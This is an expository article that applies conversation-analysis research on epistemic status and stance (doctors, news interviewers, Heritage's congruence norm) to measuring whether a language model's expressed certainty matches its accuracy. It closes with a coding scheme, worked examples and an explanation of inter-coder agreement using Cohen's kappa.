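# Measuring the gap between how certain a language model sounds and what it knows

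## Knowing something and sounding as if one knows it

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask these programs factual questions every day, and the wording of each answer suggests how much to trust it. That wording can mislead people even when the answer is correct.

Suppose someone asks a model what year the first Tay Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, collapsed. The model might answer "The bridge collapsed in 1879," "I think it was 1879, but I'm not certain," or "Histories of the railway give the year as 1879." Suppose also that the model correctly answers half of the questions it is asked about moderately famous nineteenth-century dates.

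All three answers give the same, correct year, but a reader who doesn't know the date will probably respond to each differently. The flat answer gives no reason to look the date up, and a reader who trusts every flat answer of this kind will be wrong half the time. The hedged answer gives the reader a reason to check, which is sensible given the model's record. The third answer attributes the date to books, and how well that supports the date depends on whether the model had retrieved any book or had only produced a phrase that writers use when they have consulted one.

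Conversation analysts, who study recordings and detailed transcripts of people talking, have a vocabulary for this kind of mismatch. Most of it comes from John Heritage, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### Status and stance

Heritage set out the main distinction in two 2012 papers. *Epistemics in action* deals with how listeners tell an assertion from a request for information, and *The epistemic engine* deals with how differences in knowledge start and end a stretch of talk.

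Epistemic status is how much a person knows about a matter relative to the other people in the conversation. In the encyclopedia entry *Epistemic Status*, Heritage (2026) labels the more knowledgeable party K+ and the less knowledgeable one K-. The labels apply to one matter at a time, so a woman may be K+ about her own dog and K- about her neighbour's.

Status also includes the right to claim knowledge. Heritage (2026) notes in *Epistemics* that patients often know a good deal about their own condition but cannot speak about it with authority in the doctor's office. The Oxford lecture handout *Knowledge detection and the nature of knowledge* includes a puzzle from Heritage and his colleague Geoffrey Raymond in which knowledge and the right to claim it conflict. Abe has just acquired a Burmese cat, while Ben's neighbour has owned one for some time. Ben may well have seen more of the breed,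 but Abe can speak as an owner.

Epistemic stance is the knowledge or ignorance that a speaker conveys through wording. According to Heritage's *Epistemic Stance* (2026), in the simplest case an assertion conveys a knowing (K+) stance and a question conveys an unknowing (K-) stance. Heritage's 2012 definition treats epistemic status as "a somewhat enduring feature of social relationships" and stance as the moment-to-moment expression of that status through turn design, the speaker's choices of grammar, wording and order. Lindwall, Lymer and Ivarsson (2016) quote this definition in *Epistemic status and the recognizability of social actions* but dispute whether analysts can establish anyone's status in a particular case.

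In these terms the three answers about the Tay Bridge take three different stances on the strength of a single status.

### Territories of knowledge

The idea of status builds on an older idea, that people have territories of knowledge. A person's territory includes their memories, hopes, relatives, pets and household arrangements, which are theirs to know about and describe. A territory can also belong to people who share a profession, a hobby or an experience, such as escaping an earthquake.

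William Labov and David Fanshel gave the first version of a classification based on who knows what in a 1977 book on psychotherapy sessions. For a speaker A and a listener B, an A-event is something A knows and B does not, such as A's headache. A B-event is the reverse. An AB-event is something both know, such as a meal they have just eaten together. Two further classes cover what everybody present knows and what is open to dispute. Some languages build the division into their grammar. Japanese speakers, for example, can end a sentence with *yo* to mark an A-event or *ne* to mark an AB-event.

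The linguist Akio Kamio replaced these classes with a gradient. As Nagel (2019) explains in *Epistemic Territory*, Kamio gave each piece of information a value from 0 to 1 for each party, according to how deep it lies inside that party's territory. These values help explain why one speaker will say "Summer in Alaska is beautiful" and another "I hear summer in Alaska is beautiful."

Heritage kept the gradient but dropped Kamio's numbers. A model that gets half of its dates right still knows more about them than a user who knows none, so a bare ranking makes the model K+ and a plain assertion suits its position. To see the problem with the flat answer about the Tay Bridge, one must also ask how much the model knows. Measuring the mismatch therefore requires something closer to Kamio's numbers than to a plus and a minus.

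### From question to assertion

Stance also comes in degrees. Nagel borrows an example from Heritage in which a doctor filling in a patient's history might ask "Are you married?" or "You're married, aren't you?", or might say "You're married." With the first wording, the doctor claims almost no knowledge. With the second, the doctor treats marriage as likely and asks for confirmation. With the third, the doctor comes closest to claiming to know already.

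The linguist Dwight Bolinger proposed in 1977 that a continuous scale runs from questions to assertions. Levinson (2012), in *Interrogative intimations*, places "He went, did he" about halfway along it, depending a little on tone of voice. "Maybe he went" is a weak assertion, close on the scale to "He went, right?", although the first has the grammar of a statement and the second ends in a question. Speakers move along the scale with adverbs, tags and intonation.

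Two of the ways to do so correspond to the second and third Tay Bridge answers. Epistemic modality adjusts how likely a claim sounds, as in "He may have robbed the bank." Evidentials show the source of a claim, such as whether the speaker saw the thing, inferred it or heard it from somebody else. Heritage reports that 57 per cent of the more than 400 languages in one worldwide survey mark source grammatically. English instead has optional words and phrases such as "apparently" and "they say". These, along with others such as "probably" and "I think", are epistemic markers, which signal certainty, doubt or the source of a claim.

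### Two speakers who correct themselves

People take some care over this, which is easiest to see when they change what they are saying mid-sentence. Heritage gives two examples.

In the first, Lesley telephones Hal and tells him that she rang him, she thinks, the night before. She goes on "But you were-" and stops. She was about to assert where Hal had been, which is a B-event, meaning something Hal knows and Lesley does not. She starts again with "were you out?" and then wonders aloud whether she rang the night before that. Hal says he expects it was the earlier night, since they were dancing on Tuesday.

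Presumably nobody had answered when Lesley telephoned, which suggested that Hal was out but wasn't enough evidence for her to tell him so. Her repair changes only the word order, from "you were" to "were you", and this moves her from a K+ stance to a K- one.

The second case is a call to 911, the American emergency number. A bystander reports a traffic accident, and the call-taker checks that nobody is hurt. The caller first agrees outright, saying "No they're not injured." Without a pause he changes this to "They don't look injured", and then to "They say they're fine right now", adding that it always happens after.

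Each version is a weaker claim than the one before it. A bystander at the roadside cannot know that people are uninjured, but he can know how they look, and he can certainly know what they told him. He weakens his claim without using a word like "probably", by moving from stating a fact to reporting what he sees and then what he has heard.

The last step is hard to place on a single scale of certainty. Hearsay normally counts as weaker than seeing for oneself, and the caller now claims less in his own name, but the people he quotes are best placed to feel whether something hurts. A model's attributed answer is hard to place for the same reason. "Histories give the year as 1879" could be weaker than stating the year outright, or better supported if a real history gives that year.

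### Why listeners rely on the match

Lesley and the 911 caller both corrected their wording to match what they knew. Heritage calls this match between stance and status "congruence" and treats it as a norm. People expect it of one another and can call a speaker to account for breaking it. The norm helps listeners because, if speakers generally claim only what they know, their wording is evidence of what they know.

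Heritage suggests a second benefit, which is speed. People begin planning a reply while the other person is still talking, so they need to know early whether they are hearing a question or a statement. Grammar often signals this too late. In 314 languages, for example, the particle that marks a yes-or-no question comes at the end of the sentence. A listener who already knows which person is better informed has a clue from the start.

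Reliance of this kind does harm when how a speaker sounds doesn't match what they know. Nagel describes conversation as a levelling process, in which two parties talk until they agree on what they know. If one party sounds knowledgeable but is ignorant, and the other accepts the claim, the other ends up worse off than before. Someone who does know can also lose knowledge by giving way to an unfounded challenge. Both can happen without anyone lying, because speakers may claim in good faith to know things they don't. This is a useful precedent for work on language models, since researchers can compare a model's wording with its record of accuracy without first deciding whether the model intends anything.

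Human listeners can also judge what a speaker knows from more than the speaker's words. Heritage observes that in most ordinary talk, people treat who has access to what information as more or less settled. They know that a man can speak for his own plans and that a stranger cannot. Human expertise also tends to cluster, as the Oxford handout points out, so a person who knows one fact in a field probably knows related ones. Users have much less of this evidence about a model, so they have to rely more on its wording. Asking a question casts the user as less knowledgeable (K-) and the model as more knowledgeable (K+) before the model answers, and a correct date for one bridge is a poor guide to whether the next will be correct.

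Congruence has recognised exceptions. Heritage illustrates the best known with two exchanges in which A asks the time and B says three fifteen. In one, A replies "Oh thank you", which shows that the question was real. In the other, A replies "That's right. Well done!", which shows that A already knew the time and was testing B. Teachers routinely ask exam questions like this. Barristers and news interviewers also seldom ask because they don't know the answer. They usually want to get it on the record. Nagel adds the listener who already knows the news but says "oh, wow" to spare the teller's feelings.

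Researchers who test language models, like examiners, already have the correct answers, so they can tell, for example, that a model gets half of its dates right. An ordinary user who asks the same question has no answer key to check the response against.

### When status overrides form

Assertions don't always work as K+ turns, and questions don't always work as K- turns. Heritage's central claim in 2012 was that a speaker's status consistently takes precedence over grammatical form when listeners decide whether a turn gives information or asks for it.

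Labov and Fanshel proposed an early version of this idea in their rule that when A makes a statement about a B-event, something B knows and A doesn't, B hears a request for confirmation. In one test, an interviewer talked with New Yorkers about life in the city and was told to say, in a flat voice, "And you never called the police" whenever someone mentioned a burglary. The sentence had the grammar and falling tone of a statement, but everyone treated it as a question, evidently because only they could know whether they had called. A doctor's "You're married" works on a patient in the same way.

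A softer version occurs in a telephone call between two friends, Emma and Nancy. Emma, who knows only that she heard the engaged tone, remarks that Nancy's line has been busy. Nancy responds by explaining that her father's wife had called and that they always talk for a long time. The sociologist Anita Pomerantz gave the name "fishing" to this practice of stating the little one knows and leaving the other person to supply the rest.

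Yes-or-no questions are commonly phrased as statements. The Oxford handout cites a count by Tanya Stivers of such questions in American English, in which 63 per cent had the grammar of a statement, 31 per cent had the grammar of a question and 6 per cent ended in a tag. Only about half of those with statement grammar had a strongly rising tone, so intonation alone cannot explain how listeners recognise them as questions. Levinson also did fieldwork on Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, which has no question form for yes-or-no questions apart from tags. In the recordings he examined, questions and answers had the same pitch. He concludes that listeners almost certainly go by who is the authority on the matter.

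The override also works in the other direction. Shelley's friend accuses her of dropping her girlfriends whenever a man is involved, and Shelley asks when else she has ever done that. Heritage interprets this question as a protest because Shelley knows her own history best.

A score for how certain a sentence sounds, based only on its words, measures stance. How a reader takes the sentence also depends on what the reader thinks the writer knows. A user who sees a model as an authority may treat even a tentative answer as information.

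### Where a model's wording comes from

Lesley had a reason to stop after "But you were-", since Hal was on the line and knew where he had been. The wording of a model's answer comes mostly from training instead.

Developers begin by training a base model only to predict text. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous body of writing produces a model that can continue almost any document plausibly.

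A token probability is the number the finished model assigns to one possible next token, given everything before it. The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Suppose the model has produced "The bridge collapsed in" and splits the year 1879 into two tokens. If it gives "18" a probability of 0.9 and then gives "79" a probability of 0.55, the whole year has a probability of 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.5. To produce text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats.

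A language model produces words of doubt by the same procedure as the rest of its answer. "I think" has a token probability, as "1879" does, and in the hedged answer the model produces "I think" first, though its internal calculations may already bear on the year. But the procedure doesn't require "I think" to become more likely as "1879" becomes less likely. A base model will learn that pattern only to the extent that the writers of its training text followed it, and even then it would be reproducing those writers' doubts about their own knowledge. It also tends to match the kind of document it seems to be continuing, stating things flatly in an encyclopedia article and tentatively in a forum post.

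A base model is awkward to use because it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In one type, instruction tuning, they train the model to predict good replies to example requests. Someone who wrote a reply about the Tay Bridge probably looked up the date and then stated it plainly, so the writer was as certain as the reply sounded. A model trained on many such replies may learn to state dates plainly, including dates that rarely appeared in its training data.

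In preference training, a person or another model compares two replies to the same request and chooses the better one. Training then makes replies like the chosen ones more probable. Judges who can't check a date but like an assured tone would unintentionally reward sounding certain, whether or not the model knows the answer. Judges who marked down confident errors would discourage unwarranted certainty. Many developers now add a stage in which the model writes out its reasoning on problems before answering and is rewarded for correct answers.

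Language models do not express doubt in the same pattern as people. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separates epistemic markers with genuine grounding from those that only perform hesitancy, and compares texts by language models, human experts and human non-experts. The performed markers had an average density of 0.114 in the models' texts, against 0.057 for the experts and 0.058 for the non-experts. Since the two human groups were almost the same, the models' extra hesitancy does not look like the ordinary caution of people who know less. But the comparison does not measure whether hedges coincide with errors, and a model that hedges twice as often as people do could still be hedging on the answers it gets wrong.

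## How doctors and news interviewers show the grounds of what they say

Counting hedges captures only part of what a speaker conveys about a claim. A doctor can tell a patient "It's sinusitis" or "You have a blocked nose and pain over both cheeks, so it's sinusitis." Neither sentence contains a hedge, but only the second gives the doctor's reasons. Conversation analysts have recorded many doctors and news interviewers making choices like this in front of people who can object.

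### Three formats for a diagnosis

Peräkylä (1998), in *Authority and accountability*, analysed more than 100 video-recorded consultations in Finnish primary care and identified three ways doctors state a diagnosis. In the first, plain assertion, the doctor names the illness, as in "It is X." In the second, the doctor refers to evidence without saying what it is, usually through the verb, as in "It seems to be X." In the third, the doctor describes specific observations as evidence for the diagnosis.

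"It seems to be X" sounds less certain than "It is X," but it also tells the patient that the doctor is relying on evidence, such as the look of an eardrum or the sound of a chest. "Maybe it's X" would also sound less certain, but it wouldn't imply that the doctor had examined anything.

Peräkylä found that doctors word a diagnosis differently depending on when in the visit they give it. In an imagined case, a doctor who has just looked into a child's ear can simply say "It's an ear infection", because the parent watched the examination and can connect it with the diagnosis. If the doctor is relying on a blood test, or names the illness after ten minutes of talk about something else, the parent can't easily make that connection, so the doctor has more reason to explain the evidence. A plain assertion can therefore claim less than it seems to in a transcript, because the listener may have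 seen evidence that the speaker didn't mention.

Peräkylä concluded that doctors treat themselves as accountable for the evidence behind a diagnosis and do not claim unconditional authority over patients. This qualifies an older sociological view that medical authority comes with the profession. That view is still partly right. In *Problems and Prospects in the Study of Physician-Patient Interaction*, a review of thirty years of research, Heritage and Maynard (2006) report that patients tend to accept a diagnosis as the judgement of a licensed expert, usually saying little in reply.

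Peräkylä (2002), in *Agency and authority*, examined 71 diagnostic statements from the Finnish recordings and found that patients more often went beyond acknowledging the diagnosis when the doctor had spelled out the evidence. In these replies, some patients agreed, and others described further symptoms, rejected the diagnosis or discussed the interpretation of the evidence. Even those who disagreed treated the doctor as the final authority on medical reasoning.

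It is plausible that hearing the evidence prompts patients to speak. A patient who hears "Your chest is clear, so it's a virus" can answer that it was wheezing last night, while "It's a virus" gives the patient nothing specific to answer. But this association doesn't prove it, because doctors may explain themselves most fully when they expect disagreement, and those patients would have had more to say anyway.

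American doctors often hedge their diagnoses. Heritage and McArthur (2019), in *The diagnostic moment*, studied 201 conditions that 71 physicians treated in the western United States. For only 53 per cent of the conditions did the doctor state a diagnosis at the point in the visit where one is due and the patient can respond, which the paper calls a "diagnostic moment". The doctors hedged or otherwise expressed doubt in 66 per cent of these diagnoses. Patients gave little or no response 59 per cent of the time.

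Patients who stay silent after a diagnosis may not be convinced by it. Heritage and Maynard note that some are waiting to hear about treatment, and that some who receive bad news stay silent out of stoicism. The diagnosis stands unless the patient questions it, for example by asking "You don't think it's strep?" Silence after a proposed treatment, however, puts pressure on the doctor to justify the treatment, and the doctor sometimes changes it.

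### Evidence from doctors who were wrong

*Diagnostic statements*, a small study, found that clinicians who reached the wrong diagnosis cited more evidence than those who reached the right one. Half of the clinicians were wrong, and they cited specific observations 14 times, against 9 times for the half who were right. They also spent on average 30 seconds less taking the patient's history and 30 seconds more giving the diagnosis. This is a reason to doubt that a measurement can treat evidence in an answer as a sign of knowledge.

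The numbers are too small to show that citing evidence is a warning sign of error. A clinician who asked too few questions might have had more to justify afterwards, or a harder conversation might have led to both the error and the long explanation. *The pragmatics of diagnostic uncertainty* describes a similar pattern in 16 role-played consultations. In those linked to diagnostic error, clinicians relied heavily on evidence and expressed their uncertainty indirectly. Still, a listener cannot assume that a diagnosis is more likely to be correct because the clinician gives reasons for it.

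### What a doctor's question takes for granted

Doctors also reveal what they believe when they ask questions. In "Questioning in Medicine" (2010), Heritage explains that the design of a medical question conveys the doctor's expectations and so limits how a patient can appropriately respond. Doctors follow two principles. By default they "optimise", wording the question so that its grammar favours an answer reporting no problem, as in "No trouble sleeping?" (an invented example). They also follow "problem attentiveness", which means taking account of the trouble the patient came about. A doctor who asked "No chest pain?" of a patient who had come in with chest pain would seem not to have listened.

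A single word in a question can make one answer more likely. *Asking the right question for the patient in front of you*, an InSight+ column for Australian clinicians, gives the example of "do you have any heart problems", where "any" makes patients more likely to answer "no". Heritage and Maynard report a test of this effect. The number of concerns left unaddressed fell by up to half when doctors asked whether patients had "some" other concerns to address that day, but did not fall when they asked about "any" other concerns.

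A doctor's opening question shows how much the doctor claims to know already. A doctor who asks "What can I do for you today?" claims to know almost nothing, while one who asks "Sore throat and runny nose for two days, huh?" states the complaint and leaves the patient to confirm it. According to Heritage and Maynard, patients' answers to the first kind of question are on average four times as long.

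Listeners can also draw the wrong conclusion from this kind of wording. Some parents describe only their child's symptoms, while others suggest a diagnosis such as an ear infection. Doctors were more likely to think that the parents who suggested a diagnosis wanted antibiotics. But parents who had said before the visit that they expected antibiotics were equally likely to use either description. When doctors thought a parent wanted antibiotics, they prescribed them 62 per cent of the time and diagnosed a middle ear infection 49 per cent of the time. When they didn't think so, the figures were 7 per cent and 13 per cent. A diagnosis can therefore shift with what the doctor thinks the parent wants, even after a physical examination.

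### Putting a claim in someone else's mouth

News interviewers have a professional duty both to stay neutral and to challenge the people they interview. *The News Interview* (Clayman and Heritage, 2002) examines how they manage this. It draws on recordings of about 250 British and American broadcasts, according to Greiffenhagen's *News Interviews* (2009).

One solution is for the interviewer to attribute the challenge to a third party. In 1985 the American interviewer Jim Lehrer told South Africa's ambassador that "the critics say" the real purpose of his government's state of emergency was to suppress political dissent, and asked whether that was true. The ambassador disputed "that premise". As Greiffenhagen points out, the ambassador did not say "your premise", so he accepted that Lehrer was only reporting the view.

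News interviewers state some claims in their own voice and attribute others to someone else. *Questions in Broadcast Journalism* (Clayman, 2007) gives an example from an interview with Senator Robert Dole. The journalist stated in his own voice that President Reagan had won a landslide, which was a matter of public record. He then introduced the claim that Reagan's programmes were in trouble with "It is said", and attributed a complaint about leadership in Congress to "some people at the White House". In another interview, the journalist attributed only the word "collaborator" to an ambassador who had used it earlier.

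The bystander who told the 911 call-taker "They say they're fine right now" also attributed his claim, because he couldn't know how the people felt. The journalist interviewing Dole may have been quite sure that the programmes were in trouble, but he attributed the claim because it was contentious and he didn't want to be responsible for it. Scoring every "they say" as a sign of doubt would be correct for the bystander but might be wrong for the journalist.

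Clayman also describes an interviewer who changed course mid-sentence. A Reagan official had just said that the United States would not comply with arms agreements on its own. The interviewer began "But isn't this-", stopped, and started again with what conservative critics had argued. The new version was a flat statement that contradicted the official, but it committed the interviewer to less than the question would have, because he attributed it to the critics. Lesley, on the telephone to Hal, had weakened her claim in the opposite way, by changing a statement into a question.

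### Questions that people answer by disagreeing

The interviewer had good reason to abandon "isn't this", because questions that begin "Isn't it", "Don't you" or "Didn't you" are grammatically requests for information but favour "yes" so strongly that people often treat them as opinions. At a 1997 news conference, a journalist used "didn't you" to ask President Clinton whether, in his zeal for campaign funds, he had put the Vice President and others in a very vulnerable position. Clinton replied, "I disagree with that," which, as Clayman points out, treats the question as a viewpoint.

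Interviewers know that negative questions can sound like statements of their own views. In an exchange that Greiffenhagen reproduces, Sam Donaldson twice asked the US budget director, Richard Darman, "Isn't it a fact" that a rescue of savings banks would cost taxpayers more than necessary. Darman answered that the government was handling part of the money "in just the way you want". Donaldson interrupted to say that he was only asking a question, not expressing his personal views. Heritage and Clayman (2013) note that negative questions have become more common at US presidential news conferences since the 1950s, with the Nixon administration as the turning point. They treat this growth as a measure of how far journalists depart from formal neutrality.

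Similarly, an interviewer who asks "Why did you sign on to the policy?" is seeking an explanation, while one who asks "How could you sign on to such a policy?" implies that no acceptable explanation exists.

A claim can be harder to dispute when the speaker takes it for granted instead of stating it. In 1979 a BBC interviewer asked the miners' leader Arthur Scargill to explain the difference between "your Marxism" and another man's communism. The interviewer used no word of certainty or doubt about Scargill's politics, but any direct answer would have accepted that he was a Marxist. Scargill began as if to answer, with "The difference is", and then said that the press called him a Marxist and that he had never called himself one.

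People who answer questions can also sound certain by changing the claim. When asked in 1998 whether it was true that he had had no sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship. That is accurate." Greiffenhagen notes that Clinton switched from the past tense to the present. His answer sounded certain but left open whether there had been a relationship before.

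### Reporting what one knows and giving an opinion

The weight an answer carries also depends on the speaker's role. Roth (2002), in *Social epistemology in broadcast news interviews*, studied how interview participants show who they think is in a position to know about the news. Interviewers' questions can treat a guest as reporting first-hand knowledge or as offering an opinion.

Clayman's transcripts contain clear cases of each. When a journalist asked Senator Gary Hart "Did you have an affair with Miss Rice?", he assumed Hart knew the answer. Another journalist asked the economist Walter Adams why people who would never control a billion-dollar corporation should care about mergers. The journalist wanted a judgement, and another economist could reasonably have given a different one.

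People can't believably answer "I don't know" when asked about something they know first-hand. A BBC interviewer asked the politician Edward Heath three times whether he liked his rival Harold Wilson. Heath could not plausibly say he didn't know, so he said that politics was about working with people, not liking them. The third time, he said only that it would "have to remain to be seen".

Interviewers take on roles too. They ask questions, especially harsh ones, on behalf of "people watching", which makes the challenge look like a matter of public interest. They also avoid saying "oh" or "yeah" after an answer, because in ordinary talk these words mark the speaker as the person receiving the information, and in a broadcast that person is supposed to be the viewer.

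The role a speaker assigns to someone else can affect a decision. Heritage and Maynard describe a study of telephone reviews in which doctors working for insurers decided whether to approve ear surgery for children. Some reviewers opened by asking for specific missing information, as an official would. Others opened with open-ended questions about the case, as if consulting a colleague. The odds of approval were three times as high after the collegial opening, although the reviewers were supposed to apply the same written criteria.

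### The same formats in a model's answer

A language model can produce all of these formats. Suppose a user writes "I have an itchy, ring-shaped patch on my arm. What is it?" and sends no photograph. The answers below are invented examples.

| Format | Invented model answer | What the wording relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | "It's ringworm." | The model's unstated authority |
| Indirect reference to evidence | "It looks like ringworm." | An inspection that the model has not made |
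| Evidence spelled out | "The patch is itchy and ring-shaped, so it's ringworm." | The user's own description |
| Attribution | "Dermatologists would call this ringworm." | Experts whom the model does not name |
| Negative question | "Isn't that ringworm?" | The user's likely agreement |
| Presupposition | "Your ringworm should clear up with an antifungal cream." | A diagnosis that the model treats as settled |
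| Professional role | "In my clinical experience, this is ringworm." | A career that the model has not had |

The difference between a doctor and a model is clearest in plain assertions. A doctor who says "It's ringworm" is licensed and has usually just examined the arm in front of the patient, so the patient has reasons to accept the diagnosis beyond the sentence itself. A user who reads the same words from a model has no licence or visible examination to go by. The model may well be good at recognising ringworm from descriptions, but nothing in the exchange shows the user how good.

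Spelling out the evidence helps less here than it would in a doctor's office. A doctor can report something the patient couldn't see, such as the result of a skin scraping, but the invented answer only repeats what the user said. It does show the step from the symptoms to the diagnosis, so a user who knows that eczema can also form round, itchy patches could challenge it. A user who doesn't know this may find the answer more convincing, even though the repeated symptoms don't rule out eczema.

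A patient can also ask a doctor "What makes you say that?" and the doctor can point to the arm or the test result. A model will answer too, but it produces that answer in the same way as the first one, and the reason it gives may not be what led it to say ringworm. If a system has retrieved a medical page and links to it, the user can at least open and read it. "Dermatologists would call this ringworm" gives the user no source to check, even if it makes the answer sound more authoritative.

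Roth's distinction between knowledge and opinion is also awkward to apply to a model. A model has no first-hand knowledge of the user's arm, though a phrase such as "in my experience" implies that it has some. Without the phrase, the basis for the claim is still unclear, because "It's ringworm" could be what a reference book says about such patches or the model's own guess. The user may give more weight to the reference book than to the guess.

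These differences affect what a measurement has to record. If a program splits answers into separate statements and scores the certainty of each, it will score "Your ringworm should clear up with an antifungal cream" as a fairly cautious claim about a cream, because of "should". It may not score the claim that matters most to the user, that the patch is ringworm, because the answer presupposes it. Similarly, a program that goes by grammar would mistake "Isn't that ringworm?" for a request for information.

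An evaluation needs to record evidence and attribution separately from the certainty score. "It's ringworm" and "The patch is itchy and ring-shaped, so it's ringworm" are about equally certain, but the second also gives the user evidence to check. When the model attributes an answer, the evaluation should record whether it names a source the user can find and whether it endorses the source's claim. It should also record any role the model claims, since "in my clinical experience" adds authority without making the diagnosis sound more certain.

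A certainty score must also apply to the claim the user asked about. Suppose the user then asks whether the cream is safe during pregnancy, and the model replies, "No study has shown that it causes harm." This sentence expresses complete certainty, but it could be true even if nobody had ever studied the cream in pregnant women. Like Clinton's change of tense, it answers a narrower question than the one asked. A high score for it would not measure how firmly the model claimed that the cream was safe.

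## Coding how much certainty an answer claims

Comparing how certain an answer sounds with what the model knows requires turning the answer's wording into scores. A coder, either a person or a program, splits the answer into separate assertions, marks the features that affect how certain each one sounds, and then gives each assertion a stance level.

### Splitting the answer into assertions

An answer can express much more certainty about some claims than others. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give the example of a reply that states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." A single score for the whole reply would understate the certainty expressed about his profession and overstate the certainty expressed about his birth year. They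 therefore score the two claims separately and apply the hedges only to the birth year.

It isn't always obvious which claim a hedge applies to. In one experiment, a model had to name the producer of "Right Now". It wrote "I'm not certain which 'Right Now' you are referring to" and then named two producers of the Van Halen song without hedging. The hedge is about which song the question means, so a coder should still treat the claim about the producers as a plain assertion.

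Some researchers code whole sentences instead of individual claims, because a program can find sentences easily. Liu and Cohan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, but they also told the models to use at most one epistemic marker per sentence and discarded sentences with more. In ordinary answers, a sentence often makes several claims. It may also presuppose one, as "Your ringworm should clear up" presupposes that the user has ringworm, and the coder has to list that claim separately.

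### Marking features and choosing a level

For each assertion, the coder marks six features:

- Grammatical form: whether the claim comes as a statement, a question or a statement with a tag.
- Modal words: markers such as "may", "probably" and "definitely".
- Evidence: any observation or reason that the answer gives for the claim.
- Attribution: whether the answer credits the claim to somebody else, and whether the user could find that source.
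- Presupposition: whether the answer takes the claim for granted instead of stating it.
- Precision: how exact any figure is, since "in 17 days" claims more than "in a few weeks".

Precision is easy to overlook because an answer can be vague without hedging. In one experimental condition, Yona and colleagues told models to give a coarser answer when they were unsure of the details. A model that replies "in the nineteenth century" instead of "in 1879" claims less but sounds just as certain.

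The coder then needs an ordered set of levels, such as the seven-step scale in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026). It runs from "completely certain" through "highly certain", "somewhat certain", "somewhat uncertain", "considerably uncertain" and "highly uncertain" to "completely uncertain". Coders also need to distinguish certainty from how likely an event is, which the paper measures on a separate scale from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely". For example, "This drug very rarely causes a rash" is a firm statement about a small risk, so a coder who treated "rarely" as a hedge would score its certainty too low.

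Suppose a user writes, "I twisted my ankle yesterday. It's swollen, but I can walk on it. Is it broken?" and a model answers, "You can walk on it, so it probably isn't broken. Your sprain should heal in two to six weeks. Doctors say ice helps with the swelling."

| Assertion | Form | Modal word | Evidence | Attribution | Figure | Stance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ankle isn't broken | Statement | "probably" | The user can walk on it | None | None | Somewhat certain |
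| The injury is a sprain | Presupposed by "your sprain" | None | None | None | None | Completely certain |
| It will heal in two to six weeks | Statement | "should" | None | None | A four-week range | Somewhat certain |
| Ice helps with the swelling | Reported statement | None | None | Unnamed doctors | None | Highly certain |

The coder does not count "You can walk on it" as a separate claim, because the sentence only repeats what the user said.

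The model hedged its answer with "probably", but the phrase "your sprain" could easily leave a reader more certain than that hedge justifies. Averaging certainty over the whole answer would hide this, and so would scoring only the first sentence.

Some of these levels are judgement calls. "Doctors say" could either endorse the claim or pass responsibility for it to the doctors. Another coder might reasonably choose "completely certain" or "somewhat certain" for the ice. A coding manual should settle such cases in advance, with examples.

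### Why coders should not know which answers are correct

A coder who knows that an answer is wrong may rate it as sounding less certain. For example, a model might word every answer as "It's X" and get half of them wrong. A coder without the answer key might rate the certainty of every answer at 0.9, while a coder with the key might find the wrong answers less convincing and rate them at 0.8. The model would then appear to sound less certain when it is wrong, even though its wording never changed.

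The bias could also go the other way, if a coder annoyed by confident errors gives them a score of 1. In both cases, the stance score partly reflects accuracy, so a later comparison between stance and accuracy would partly compare accuracy with itself.

Withholding the answer key hides which answers are wrong from a coder who doesn't know the subject. A doctor who codes medical answers will recognise many of the errors anyway, so researchers may also need to hide the content, for example by replacing "ringworm" with "condition A".

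Language models that act as coders have the same problem, since they may know the answer to almost any common question. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked models to put a number on what a speaker meant by expressions such as "probably". Seven of the ten models gave numbers much like people's. But the models' numbers changed systematically depending on whether the speaker's statement was true, and the models were influenced by their own knowledge far more than people were.

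*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a scoring prompt that tells the model to rate a sentence's certainty only by its tone, "without using any external or prior knowledge". The model may not comply, so researchers can check by giving it pairs of sentences, one true and one false, that express certainty in the same words, and seeing whether the scores match.

Two experiments give further reason to check a model's grasp of these words. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models produce epistemic expressions that fit the evidence, and found the models' performance limited and not robust. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and had them pick the best description from each of several seven-step scales. The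 models usually picked the same words for the same numbers, but the order of the words often contradicted the order of the numbers, especially on the certainty scale. Both experiments tested how models choose words, which is a different task from scoring someone else's words.

### How far two coders agree

If two trained coders score the same assertions differently, the scores depend partly on who did the coding. The simplest check is the percentage of assertions on which they agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

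κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose Anna and Tom each sort the same 100 assertions into "flat" and "hedged". Anna calls 75 of them flat and Tom calls 60 flat. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, we would expect both to choose "flat" for 0.75 × 0.60 = 45 per cent of the assertions and "hedged" for 0.25 × 0.40 = 10 per cent, for a total agreement of 55 per cent. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67, which means they achieved two-thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance.

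With these totals, Anna must have called 15 assertions flat that Tom called hedged, and never the reverse. This suggests that they draw the line between flat and hedged differently. Tom may count "should" as a hedge while Anna doesn't, and a clearer rule could fix this.

When models rarely hedge, coders can reach high raw agreement largely by chance. If Anna and Tom each coded 95 of the 100 assertions as flat, they would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, and an observed agreement of 91 per cent would give a kappa of only about 0.05. For a seven-step scale, researchers normally use a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements between neighbouring levels less than those between opposite ends.

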